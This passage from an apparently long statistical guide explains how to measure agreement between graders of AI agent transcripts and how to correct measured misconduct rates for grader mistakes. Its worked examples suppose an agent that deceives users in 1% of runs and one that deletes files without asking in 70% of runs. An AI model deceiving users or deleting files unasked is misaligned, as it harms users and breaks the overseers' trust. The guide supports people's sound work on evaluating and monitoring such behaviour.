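*Krippendorff's alpha* uses disagreement instead, with α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement). The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 differ. Since 26 of the labels are yes, this is 2 × 26 × 174 / (200 × 199) = 0.227, so alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.227 = 0.56. For two graders and yes-or-no labels, alpha is nearly always close to kappa. It is more useful when there are several graders, when some graders skipped transcripts, or when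 the labels are scores, since it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but replaces e with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes labels. With q = 0.13, 2q(1 − q) is 0.226, and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.226) / (1 − 0.226) = 0.87. AC1 also works for more than two graders.

Three chance-corrected measures of agreement on the same 100 transcripts give 0.56, 0.56 and 0.87. Many papers describe such numbers with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, where 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On that scale, the graders' agreement is moderate by two of the measures and almost perfect by the third.

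### The dispute over kappa

If the behaviour were common and the same two graders' counts were 45, 5, 5 and 45, they would again agree on 90% of transcripts, but kappa would be 0.80. Unrelated labels would match half the time, so 90% agreement would be four fifths of the way from chance (50%) to perfect agreement (100%). In the first table, unrelated labels would match 77% of the time, so 90% agreement is only a little more than halfway from 77% to 100%.

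Many researchers consider this a defect and call it the "kappa paradox". *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because some of its data sets consist almost entirely of one label, so a few mistakes would sharply lower kappa. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) makes AC1 its main measure for the same reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports percentage agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa. For yes-or-no labels PABAK is 2a − 1, so it is 0.80 for both tables and adds no information to the 90% agreement.

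AC1 is based on a different idea of chance agreement. Gwet (2008) assumes that graders are sure about most items and label the rest at random, so they can agree by luck only on the doubtful ones. Nobody knows which items those are, so their share is estimated from how evenly the labels split. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applies both measures to diagnoses of personality disorders. For one disorder, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. The lowest kappa was 0.565, and AC1 for the same pair was 0.757, which the paper describes as more in line with the percentage agreement.

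Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that a chance-corrected measure should fall when one label dominates, because high agreement is then easier to reach. They also note that 2q(1 − q) is the probability that two unrelated graders with the same share of yes labels would disagree. At a given percentage agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the behaviour gets rarer, and unrelated labels can score well above zero. In one of their examples, two graders each say yes to 90% of items and disagree as often as those shares allow, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

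The table shows how each measure treats four sets of 100 transcripts. The last row gives the averages expected from unrelated labels.

| Counts (both yes, first only, second only, both no) | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 6, 82 | 90% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 45, 5, 5, 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0, 12, 0, 88 (second grader never says yes) | 88% | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.86 |
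| Unrelated labels, 12% and 14% yes | 77% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

In the third row, a grader that never flags anything gets almost the same AC1 as one that found eight of the first grader's twelve cases. This seems to me a decisive reason not to use AC1 alone in a study of rare misconduct.

Kappa's critics are right that it depends on how common the behaviour is, as well as on the graders. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of events and wrongly flag 5% of other transcripts, with independent mistakes. If half of the transcripts contain the behaviour, their kappa is 0.72. If only 5% do, it falls to 0.41, although the graders are just as skilled. But the lower kappa also reflects a real problem, since about half of the transcripts that each grader flags are now false alarms. AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88 over the same change.

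Researchers therefore should not compare kappas from studies with very different rates, and a verbal scale such as Landis and Koch's is of little use. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries are arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* agrees with Vach and Gerke that the scale does not carry over to AC1. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which has two language models label research papers, sensibly reports percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 together.

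### Intervals for two graders

When every transcript comes from a different, randomly chosen scenario, the Wilson interval applies directly to the proportion of labels that match. For 90 matches in 100 transcripts, the interval is 83% to 94%.

Many papers report percentage agreement without an interval. In *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 100 verdicts by a language model that graded answers to clinical questions, and agreed with 93% of them. The Wilson interval is 86% to 97%. The physicians saw the model's verdicts instead of grading the answers independently, which may have raised the figure. Right and wrong answers are both common in that benchmark. If 40% of the answers were right, 93% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.85, but for two graders who each flag 5% of transcripts, it would mean a kappa of 0.26.

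The usual interval for kappa uses a standard error from Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, who found that the earlier formulas were wrong and tended to give errors that were too large. For yes-or-no labels, one can write their formula as a score for each transcript:

u = A + (1 − κ) × ( (1 − 2q₂)x + (1 − 2q₁)y )

Here A is 1 if the graders agree and 0 if not, x and y are 1 if the first and second grader say yes, and q₁ and q₂ are the graders' shares of yes labels, 0.12 and 0.14. Then

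standard error of κ = (standard deviation of u) / ( (1 − e) × √n )

In the example, u is 1.65 for the 8 transcripts that both graders flagged, 0.32 for the 4 that only the first flagged, 0.34 for the 6 that only the second flagged, and 1 for the other 82. The standard deviation of u is 0.281, so the standard error is 0.281 / (0.226 × 10) = 0.124. The 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.80, which covers three of Landis and Koch's categories.

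The average of u is 0.985, so the values for the 82 transcripts that neither grader flagged barely deviate from it. Nearly all of the variance comes from the other 18. When a behaviour is rare, the uncertainty in an agreement study comes mostly from the flagged transcripts, however many unflagged ones it includes.

The same kind of calculation gives AC1 an interval of about 0.79 to 0.95. The data are no more informative than they were for kappa, but the interval is much narrower because AC1's scale is compressed. Unrelated labels would already score 0.71.

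Some software prints a different standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. In the example it is 0.100, and using it for the confidence interval would wrongly give 0.36 to 0.75. The same mistake is common with Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two graders. Gwet argues in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that researchers systematically misuse its standard variance formula, which cannot produce valid confidence intervals.

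### How many transcripts kappa needs

The 1969 formula also lets researchers plan a study for a desired precision, as Cantor points out. The variance of kappa is some number V divided by n, and V is 100 × 0.124² ≈ 1.54 in the example. For a half-width d,

n = 1.96² × V / d²

A margin of ±0.1 therefore takes about 590 transcripts. With balanced labels and a kappa of 0.80, V is 0.36 and 139 transcripts are enough. In both cases, 100 transcripts give the percentage agreement a margin of about ±6 points.

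Published sample-size tables for kappa are often designed for testing it against a fixed value rather than estimating it to within a chosen margin. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, took its sample size of 59 from a table for testing kappa against 0.50 with 90% power. In the example with the rare behaviour, 59 transcripts would give a margin of ±0.32.

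Researchers can label fewer transcripts by selecting them so that likely events make up about half, but the measured agreement then describes that selection rather than the full set. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), three language models and three linguists scored how well 300 translations preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample had equal numbers of translations from four score bands. Alpha was 0.82 among the models and 0.69 among the linguists. On the full benchmark, where most translations score near the top, the models were within one point of each other more often than in the balanced sample (95% against 92%), but their alpha was lower, at 0.77.

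Burkert and colleagues call the balanced sample a more stringent test. That is true of percentage agreement, but a wider spread of quality tends to raise alpha. (The 0.77 is an average over languages, which may account for part of the gap.)

### A bootstrap for alpha

Alpha has no standard formula for its confidence interval, so researchers use a bootstrap that resamples whole transcripts, each with all of its labels, and recalculates alpha for each resample. The same procedure works for kappa and AC1.

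Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested confidence intervals for agreement on simulated studies with 50, 100 or 200 items, 3 to 10 raters and 2 to 5 categories. Bootstrap intervals had coverage close to 95%, and closest with 200 items. Intervals from the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa had low coverage in most cases, even with 1,000 items.

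Krippendorff's own bootstrap also had poor coverage, with a median of about 60% for 100 items. It redraws pairs of labels instead of whole items, which ignores the links between labels of the same item, and it keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Macros for the statistics packages SPSS and SAS use this version, so a researcher should check whether the software redraws pairs or whole items before trusting a narrow interval.

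Zapf and colleagues also deleted labels at random. With half of the labels missing, alpha stayed accurate, but Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% because it has to drop every item with a missing label. In practice, labels are rarely missing at random. If graders skip the transcripts they find hardest, alpha will be too high.

### Transcripts from the same scenario

Graders often disagree about a particular kind of case, such as whether a vague answer counts as misleading. If the 100 transcripts came from 20 scenarios with five runs each, all ten disagreements might come from two ambiguous scenarios. The graders would then agree on every transcript in 18 scenarios and on none in the other two. Counting scenarios instead of transcripts widens the Wilson interval from 83% to 94% to a range of 70% to 97%. The cluster bootstrap accounts for this grouping with any of the measures by resampling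 whole scenarios, with all their transcripts and labels.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots reply to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies, for example whether the reply validated a delusion. Their kappa over all 448 judgments was 0.80. But the replies came from four models answering the same 16 messages, so each message accounts for 28 judgments. If disagreements about the same message had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.7, and the 448 judgments would provide about as much information as 121 independent ones.

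The paper's main text gives kappas without confidence intervals. It reports that the best language model grader (0.75) slightly outperformed a majority vote of three (0.74), but notes that the difference is small. That difference corresponds to about two of the 448 judgments. The graders' kappas for single questions ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, each based on 64 replies. Reese and colleagues averaged each grader's results over 25 repetitions, which reduces the randomness of the grader but not the uncertainty from having 16 messages. They acknowledge that the figures for single questions may change with more samples.

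### Few positives and perfect agreement

With very few events, no method gives a useful interval for kappa. If two graders both flag one transcript out of 100 and the first also flags another, they agree on 99% of the transcripts and kappa is 0.66. The large-sample interval is 0.04 to 1.28, even though kappa cannot exceed 1. Kappa would be 1 if the second grader had flagged both transcripts, and 0 if that grader had flagged neither.

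A bootstrap avoids values above 1, but it can fail when yeses are rare. If only three of 100 transcripts have a yes from either grader, about 5% of the redraws will contain none of them. In those redraws both graders say no to everything, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *ragR* (2026) describes this case and notes that AC1 remains defined. *Whose Safety?* had this problem with a set of papers that all carried the same label by design, and reported percentage agreement and AC1 for that set.

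Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 with a standard error of zero, and every redraw of the sample also gives 1. The resulting confidence interval, from 1 to 1, is as misleading as an interval from 0% to 0% for a behaviour that did not occur. The Wilson interval for the percentage agreement still works. In the psychosis study, one grader had a kappa of 1.00 with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help. The Wilson interval for 64 matches in 64 replies starts at 94%. Counting the 16 messages instead of the 64 replies is more cautious and lowers the start to 81%.

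### Agreement between repeated runs

If an agent shows a behaviour with probability p, two independent runs have the same outcome with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The expected agreement between two runs is 50% for p = 50%, 58% for 70%, 82% for 90% and 98% for 99%. It can't fall below 50%, and it is also 98% for a behaviour with a rate of 1%, so run-to-run agreement has a prevalence problem too.

For X events in k runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of pairs that match:

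( X(X − 1) + (k − X)(k − X − 1) ) / ( k(k − 1) )

With seven events in ten runs, this gives (42 + 6)/90 = 53%. Putting the observed 70% into the first formula would give 58%, which is too high on average because that formula also pairs each run with itself.

Ten runs form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run belongs to nine of them. If one of the three runs without the behaviour had shown it, the estimated agreement would have risen from 53% to 64%, whereas changing one of 45 independent pairs would move it by only 2 points. If the true rate of the behaviour is 70%, the standard error of the agreement estimate from ten runs is 13 points, but treating the pairs as independent would give 7.

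For a single scenario, it is safer to calculate an interval for the rate and then convert it to agreement. Seven events in ten runs give a Wilson interval of 40% to 89% for the rate, and rates in that range correspond to agreement between 50% and 81%.

Agreement for a set of scenarios is the average of the scenarios' estimates, and bootstrapping over scenarios gives a confidence interval. Calculating alpha with runs in place of graders corrects for chance agreement. Two runs of the same scenario disagree with probability 2W on average, where W is the within-scenario variance, and runs of two randomly chosen scenarios disagree with probability 2μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall rate. The intraclass correlation is one minus the ratio of the first probability to the second. In the earlier example of ten scenarios with five runs each, 86% of the pairs match and alpha is 0.62, close to the 0.64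 from the variance formula. A study that reports either alpha or the intraclass correlation hardly needs to report the other.

### What an agent says it would do

When an agent's behaviour varies between runs, a single statement about what it would do cannot match every run. Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 70% of the runs of a scenario. If it says that it would delete them, its answer matches 70% of the runs, and no other single answer would match more. In general, if the agent shows the behaviour in a proportion p of runs, the highest possible agreement is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This maximum averages 75% over scenarios with rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

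If the agent said "delete" in 70% of conversations, the same rate at which it deletes, and its answers and actions varied independently, the two would match only 58% of the time. A researcher who sees only that figure may conclude that the agent describes its own behaviour badly, even though its answers have the same distribution as its actions.

Kappa also has a ceiling. If an agent shows the behaviour in 70% of runs in half of the scenarios and 30% in the other half, always naming the more common action for each scenario matches 70% of single runs. Unrelated labels would match 50%, so kappa is 0.40, which is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

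Researchers can avoid this ceiling on agreement by running every scenario several times, asking the question several times, and comparing the two rates. Comparing the statement with the majority of a few runs raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, because the majority in a small sample can differ from the agent's more common behaviour. If an agent shows the behaviour 70% of the time, the majority of five runs is wrong 16% of the time, so a statement that always gives the more common behaviour would match it in 84% of cases.

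The ceiling is also easy to overestimate. If an agent takes each of two actions half the time, the more common action in five runs makes up 69% of them on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. Researchers can avoid this by finding the most common action in one set of runs and measuring how often it occurs in another. The result will be slightly too low on average, because the most common action in the first set is sometimes not the agent's usual one.

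### Fifteen exam answers

A small agreement study can settle little, even with a proper confidence interval. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), for example, three trained examiners scored 15 Thai bar-exam essays from 0 to 10, and three language models scored the same essays with the same instructions. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models.

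The bootstrap interval for the examiners is −0.09 to 0.71, so their agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good. The models' interval is 0.54 to 0.91, and the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.76, just excludes zero.

The 15 answers were not independent, however, because five candidates had each answered the same three questions. On two of the questions, the examiners and the models both had an alpha of 0.75. On the third, the examiners' alpha was −0.34. Three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the official rules do not specify how to score such answers. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave 6 to 8. Without those three answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

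The difference between people and models therefore depends on one of the three questions. A bootstrap over questions would omit that question from 30% of its resamples, and three questions are far too few for a trustworthy interval.

It also depends on one examiner. The other two had an alpha of 0.76 with each other. Gwet (2008) points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the usual intervals account for the choice of items but treat the raters as fixed. An interval from three examiners therefore applies only to those three, and another panel might have had no strict examiners or two of them.

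The models' higher alpha doesn't make them better graders. None of the 26 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested consistently scored the disputed answers as the strict examiner did. A team that chooses the model that agrees best with a panel will tend to adopt the majority's reading of any unclear rule.

The paper calls examiners and models equivalent on the ten undisputed answers because both have an alpha of 0.75, but equal estimates from ten answers are weak evidence of equality. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests equivalence directly by replacing one human annotator at a time with a language model, bootstrapping over the same items for both groups, and testing whether the change in alpha is small enough to ignore. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on the accuracy of political claims (p = 0.155). The test therefore did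 not establish equivalence on political claims, but it also did not show that the model differs from people.

### What to print beside an agreement figure

The most useful addition is the table of counts, since readers can calculate any of the measures from it. With more than two graders, a table for each pair does the same job. A paper should also state:

- who or what the study compared, and whether the graders worked without seeing each other's labels;
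- the number of transcripts and of scenarios, and whether the researchers drew them at random or added likely events;
- percentage agreement and the name of any chance-corrected measure, each with its interval, the method, and the unit that a bootstrap redrew;
- for AC1, the value that unrelated labels would have produced;
- for repeated runs, the number per scenario, and for statements about behaviour, the estimated ceiling.

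The example with two graders can be reported in a few lines: "Two people independently labelled 100 transcripts, one from each of 100 randomly chosen scenarios. Both said yes to 8 transcripts, only the first said yes to 4, only the second said yes to 6, and both said no to 82. They agreed on 90% of transcripts (95% Wilson interval 83% to 94%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.56 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.80, large-sample formula)."

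## Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

An agreement figure such as kappa shows how often two graders differ, but not how far a grader's mistakes have moved the measured rate. The measured rate falls when the grader misses events and rises when it wrongly flags honest runs. When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate grader can flag more honest runs than dishonest ones, so the measured rate can be several times the true one.

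### Two kinds of mistake

A grader's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a run in which the behaviour occurred. Its *specificity* is the probability that it doesn't flag a run in which the behaviour didn't occur. The *false positive rate* is one minus the specificity.

Suppose an agent deceives its user in 1% of runs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 runs, about 100 will be deceptive, and the grader will flag 90 of them. It will also flag 2% of the 9,900 honest runs, which adds 198. The measured rate is therefore 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged runs are honest.

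Adding runs narrows the interval but doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. With 1,000 runs, a typical 95% Wilson interval is 2.0% to 4.1%, which already excludes the true rate. With 100,000 runs, it is 2.8% to 3.0%, which misses the true rate by a wider margin.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged runs that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
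| 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 2% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of mistake cancel at a single true rate, here 16.7%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above. The mistakes also make differences between rates look smaller. If a new version of the agent halves its true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.4%.

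For rare behaviours, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. In the example, a grader that caught every event would raise the measured rate only from 2.9% to 3.0%, while halving the false positive rate would lower it to 1.9%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the researcher knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let r be the measured rate and p the true one. Every flagged run is either an event that the grader caught or a non-event that it flagged by mistake, so

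r = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

r = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for p gives

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88 = 1%.

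The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags events and non-events equally often. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails when the index is 0, because such a grader provides no information about the true rate.

### What the correction costs in certainty

In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *validation sample*, a set of runs that people have labelled as well. With n graded runs, m₁ known events and m₀ known non-events, and writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

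( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Grading more runs shrinks only the first term. The second and third terms come from the validation sample, and dividing by the square of Youden's index makes all three larger.

Suppose the specificity of 98% comes from 4 false positives in 200 known non-events, and the sensitivity of 90% from 45 of 50 known events. The Wilson interval for the specificity is 95.0% to 99.2%, so the false positive rate could be from 0.8% to 5.0%. That range includes the measured rate of 2.9%, so every flagged run could be a false positive.

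With 10,000 graded runs, the formula gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and 97% of the variance comes from the specificity term. The 95% interval is −1.2% to 3.2%, so the corrected rate of 1% can't be distinguished from zero. Treating the sensitivity and specificity as exact would have given an interval of 0.6% to 1.4%. If the estimates stayed the same, the validation sample would need about 1,100 known non-events for the interval to exclude zero.

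*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) describes both problems in surveys of COVID-19 antibodies, where the corrected rate is often negative and its usual interval treats the test's error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen allowed for uncertain error rates, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that their interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an improved version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, as the Agresti–Coull interval does, and cuts off impossible values. For the example, this interval is 0% to 2.9%. In their simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 validation labels, its coverage stayed close to 95%, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value.

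If a team can choose how many known events and non-events to collect, the best ratio in this example, by the variance formula, is about 46 non-events to each event. Lee and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses the measured rate, but false positives inflate that rate, so the shortcut would give a ratio of only 15.

A bootstrap can combine uncertainty about the grader's error rates with uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each round of the bootstrap resampled the 82 papers with all their pairs, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the correction. This method assumes that both error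 rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs in the study. Three false positives in 94 pairs are consistent with a false positive rate of 1% to 9%, so the correction would be of little use for a category in which similar pairs are rare.

### How well a validation sample measures the grader

Kylie Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* compares intervals for *recall*, another name for sensitivity, and *precision*, the share of flagged runs that are events. The sample size for recall is the number of known events, and for precision it is the number of flagged runs. If only ten transcripts in a validation sample of 1,000 contain the event, the estimate of recall is based on those ten.

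With few events, the textbook interval and the ordinary bootstrap are as unreliable for recall as they are for a behavioural rate. When the true recall was 95% and was measured on ten events, intervals from both methods contained it about 40% of the time, while the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals remained reliable. For F1, which combines precision and recall and has no simple interval formula, Anglin recommends adding one imaginary case to each of the four cells of the table of human and machine labels before bootstrapping.

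Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes 145 known events by the Agresti–Coull method. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, people would have to read about 14,500 random transcripts to find that many.

Grouped data need a further adjustment. Anglin simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts each and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Agresti–Coull intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Coverage returned to about 95% when Anglin divided the sample size by the design effect and multiplied it by (1.96/t)², where t comes from the t distribution for that number of people. The same adjustment works for runs grouped by scenario. For example, 200 known events from 20 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.1, count as 92.

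The ordinary cluster bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow, even with about three texts per person. Adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure to the data corrected this in that case. With 30 texts per person, the bootstrap also had to redraw the texts within each person.

### Which transcripts people should check

A random validation sample is inefficient for a rare behaviour. In the example, 1,000 random transcripts would contain about ten events, and the grader would have missed only one of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains why misses are harder to measure than false positives: the flagged group is small enough to read, while the misses are scattered through a large group of mostly correct verdicts. A better procedure is:

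1. Check every flagged run, or a large random share of them if there are too many.
2. Check a random sample of the unflagged runs.
3. Weight each checked run by one divided by its probability of selection.

Suppose people check all 288 flagged runs and 712 of the 9,712 unflagged ones. They find 90 events in the flagged runs and one in the unflagged runs. Each unflagged run they checked represents 9,712/712 = 13.6 unflagged runs, so the estimated rate is (90 + 13.6)/10,000, or 1.04%.

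The weights also change the estimates of the grader's error rates. Without them, this sample gives a sensitivity of 90/91, or 99%, and a specificity of 711/909, or 78%. With them, the estimates are 87% and 98%.

The misses remain the weak point, because in about half of such studies the 712 unflagged runs would contain no missed event. The estimate would then be 0.9%, but by the bound for zero events, misses could still add up to 0.4 percentage points. A team can find misses more efficiently by checking suspicious unflagged runs more often, such as those that a second grader flagged, as long as every run has a known chance of selection and the results are reweighted accordingly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this kind of reweighting to estimate a language model's error rates on rare content. It finds that the false positive rate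 contributes most of the error there, so it spends most of its validation budget on non-violating items.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many machine labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the runs, which reveals how far the grader's rate is from the human one. The researcher then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the remaining runs:

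estimate = grader's rate on the rest − (grader's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 runs and find 12 events. The grader flags 33 runs in that sample and 2.9% of the rest. The corrected estimate is 2.9% − (3.3% − 1.2%) = 0.8%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this with a tuned version called PPI++:

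estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the rest − grader's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The researcher chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance. For this grader the best value is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 1.2% + 0.3 × (2.9% − 3.3%), or about 1.1%.

The table shows the approximate standard error of each method with 10,000 runs, 1,000 human labels and a true rate of 1%.

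| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random human labels alone | 0.31 points |
| Random labels, Rogan–Gladen | 0.55 points |
| Random labels, basic prediction-powered inference | 0.49 points |
| Random labels, PPI++ | 0.27 points |
| All flagged runs and 712 others, reweighted | 0.15 points |

When humans label a random sample of runs, two of the three corrections give worse estimates than the human labels alone. Having humans check every run the grader flagged is as precise as having them label about 4,400 random runs, but the standard error from this method is only a rough guide if they find zero or one run that the grader missed.

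Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ is the most precise of the three. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be much use.

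How much the grader helps depends on the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader below 0.2. In the example it is 0.27, so PPI++ with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 1,330 human labels would give alone. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, but this is far too few for rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs 1% of the time, 74% of random samples of 30 would contain no instances of it. The labels must also be separate from those used to improve the grader's prompt, since the grader will seem more accurate on those examples than it is on new ones.

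The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 produced false differences between identical conditions about 37% of the time.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when events are more or less common in the validation sample than in the study, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Rogan–Gladen therefore suits a team that has a fixed library of known honest and deceptive transcripts, but a team that can label some of its own study's runs will usually do better with PPI++ or the reweighted check.

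### One correction for two models

Reusing a validation sample for several models reduces the number of labels needed, but the grader may make different mistakes on each model. Suppose two agents each deceive their users in 1% of runs, but the grader's specificity is 98% for the first and 97% for the second, perhaps because the second writes longer explanations. If a researcher corrects both rates with the first agent's figures, the second agent will appear to deceive its users in 2.1% of runs.

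Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where this reversed a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the grader and one Rogan–Gladen correction shared by both models, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader's Youden index was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but overestimated the gap at 15 points.

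Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index for each model, with intervals, but similar values across models don't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models' Youden's indices did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction produced a significant gap of 9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

### What more scenarios cannot fix

If a grader favours one model, testing both models on more scenarios won't remove the bias. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect for language models that score answers from 0 to 5. Anand's variance model divides each score into effects of the system (a model with a particular prompt), the item, the judge, their interactions, and leftover noise. If all systems face the same items and judges, a strict judge or a hard item affects them equally and drops out of the comparison. The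 error variance that remains for each system is

(system × item)/I + (system × judge)/G + (system × item × judge)/(I × G) + noise/(I × G × Q)

for I items, G judges and Q repeated gradings, where each name in the formula stands for the variance of that component. The judge-by-system component measures how much individual judges favour particular systems. It is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of items, so with one judge it stays the same however many items there are.

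Anand collected about 350,000 judgments, with nine judges scoring up to 59 systems on four sets of items. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect was 0.58 points with 30 items and 0.41 with 805. If all the error had shrunk as items were added, the smallest detectable difference would have fallen to 0.11. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points on the same scale.

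The component was smaller among the six current-generation judges, and it nearly disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. That format had its own bias, because a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first. Anand did not test yes-or-no decisions about misconduct, where a clear definition might leave less room for favouritism. The component counts as error only if the claim is meant to apply beyond the judge used in the study.

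A researcher who uses one grader and bootstraps only the scenarios will miss this error. In Anand's data, doing this made the margins 1.3 to 2.8 times too small. Adding a different model as a second grader helps, but asking the first one again does little. Repeated verdicts are also correlated. In simulations from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), treating verdicts with a correlation of 0.25 as independent reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to between 48% and 59%.

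Adding graders doesn't remove a mistake they all share. On a set of news summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised Anand's reliability score from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with expert rankings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Human labels for each model can correct shared mistakes, but individual people also favour particular systems. Relative to the real differences between systems, the variation from such preferences was at least two and a half times as large among the experts as among the language models. Each person should therefore label transcripts from both models being compared, preferably without knowing which model produced them.

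## Reporting a rate and the limits of its interval

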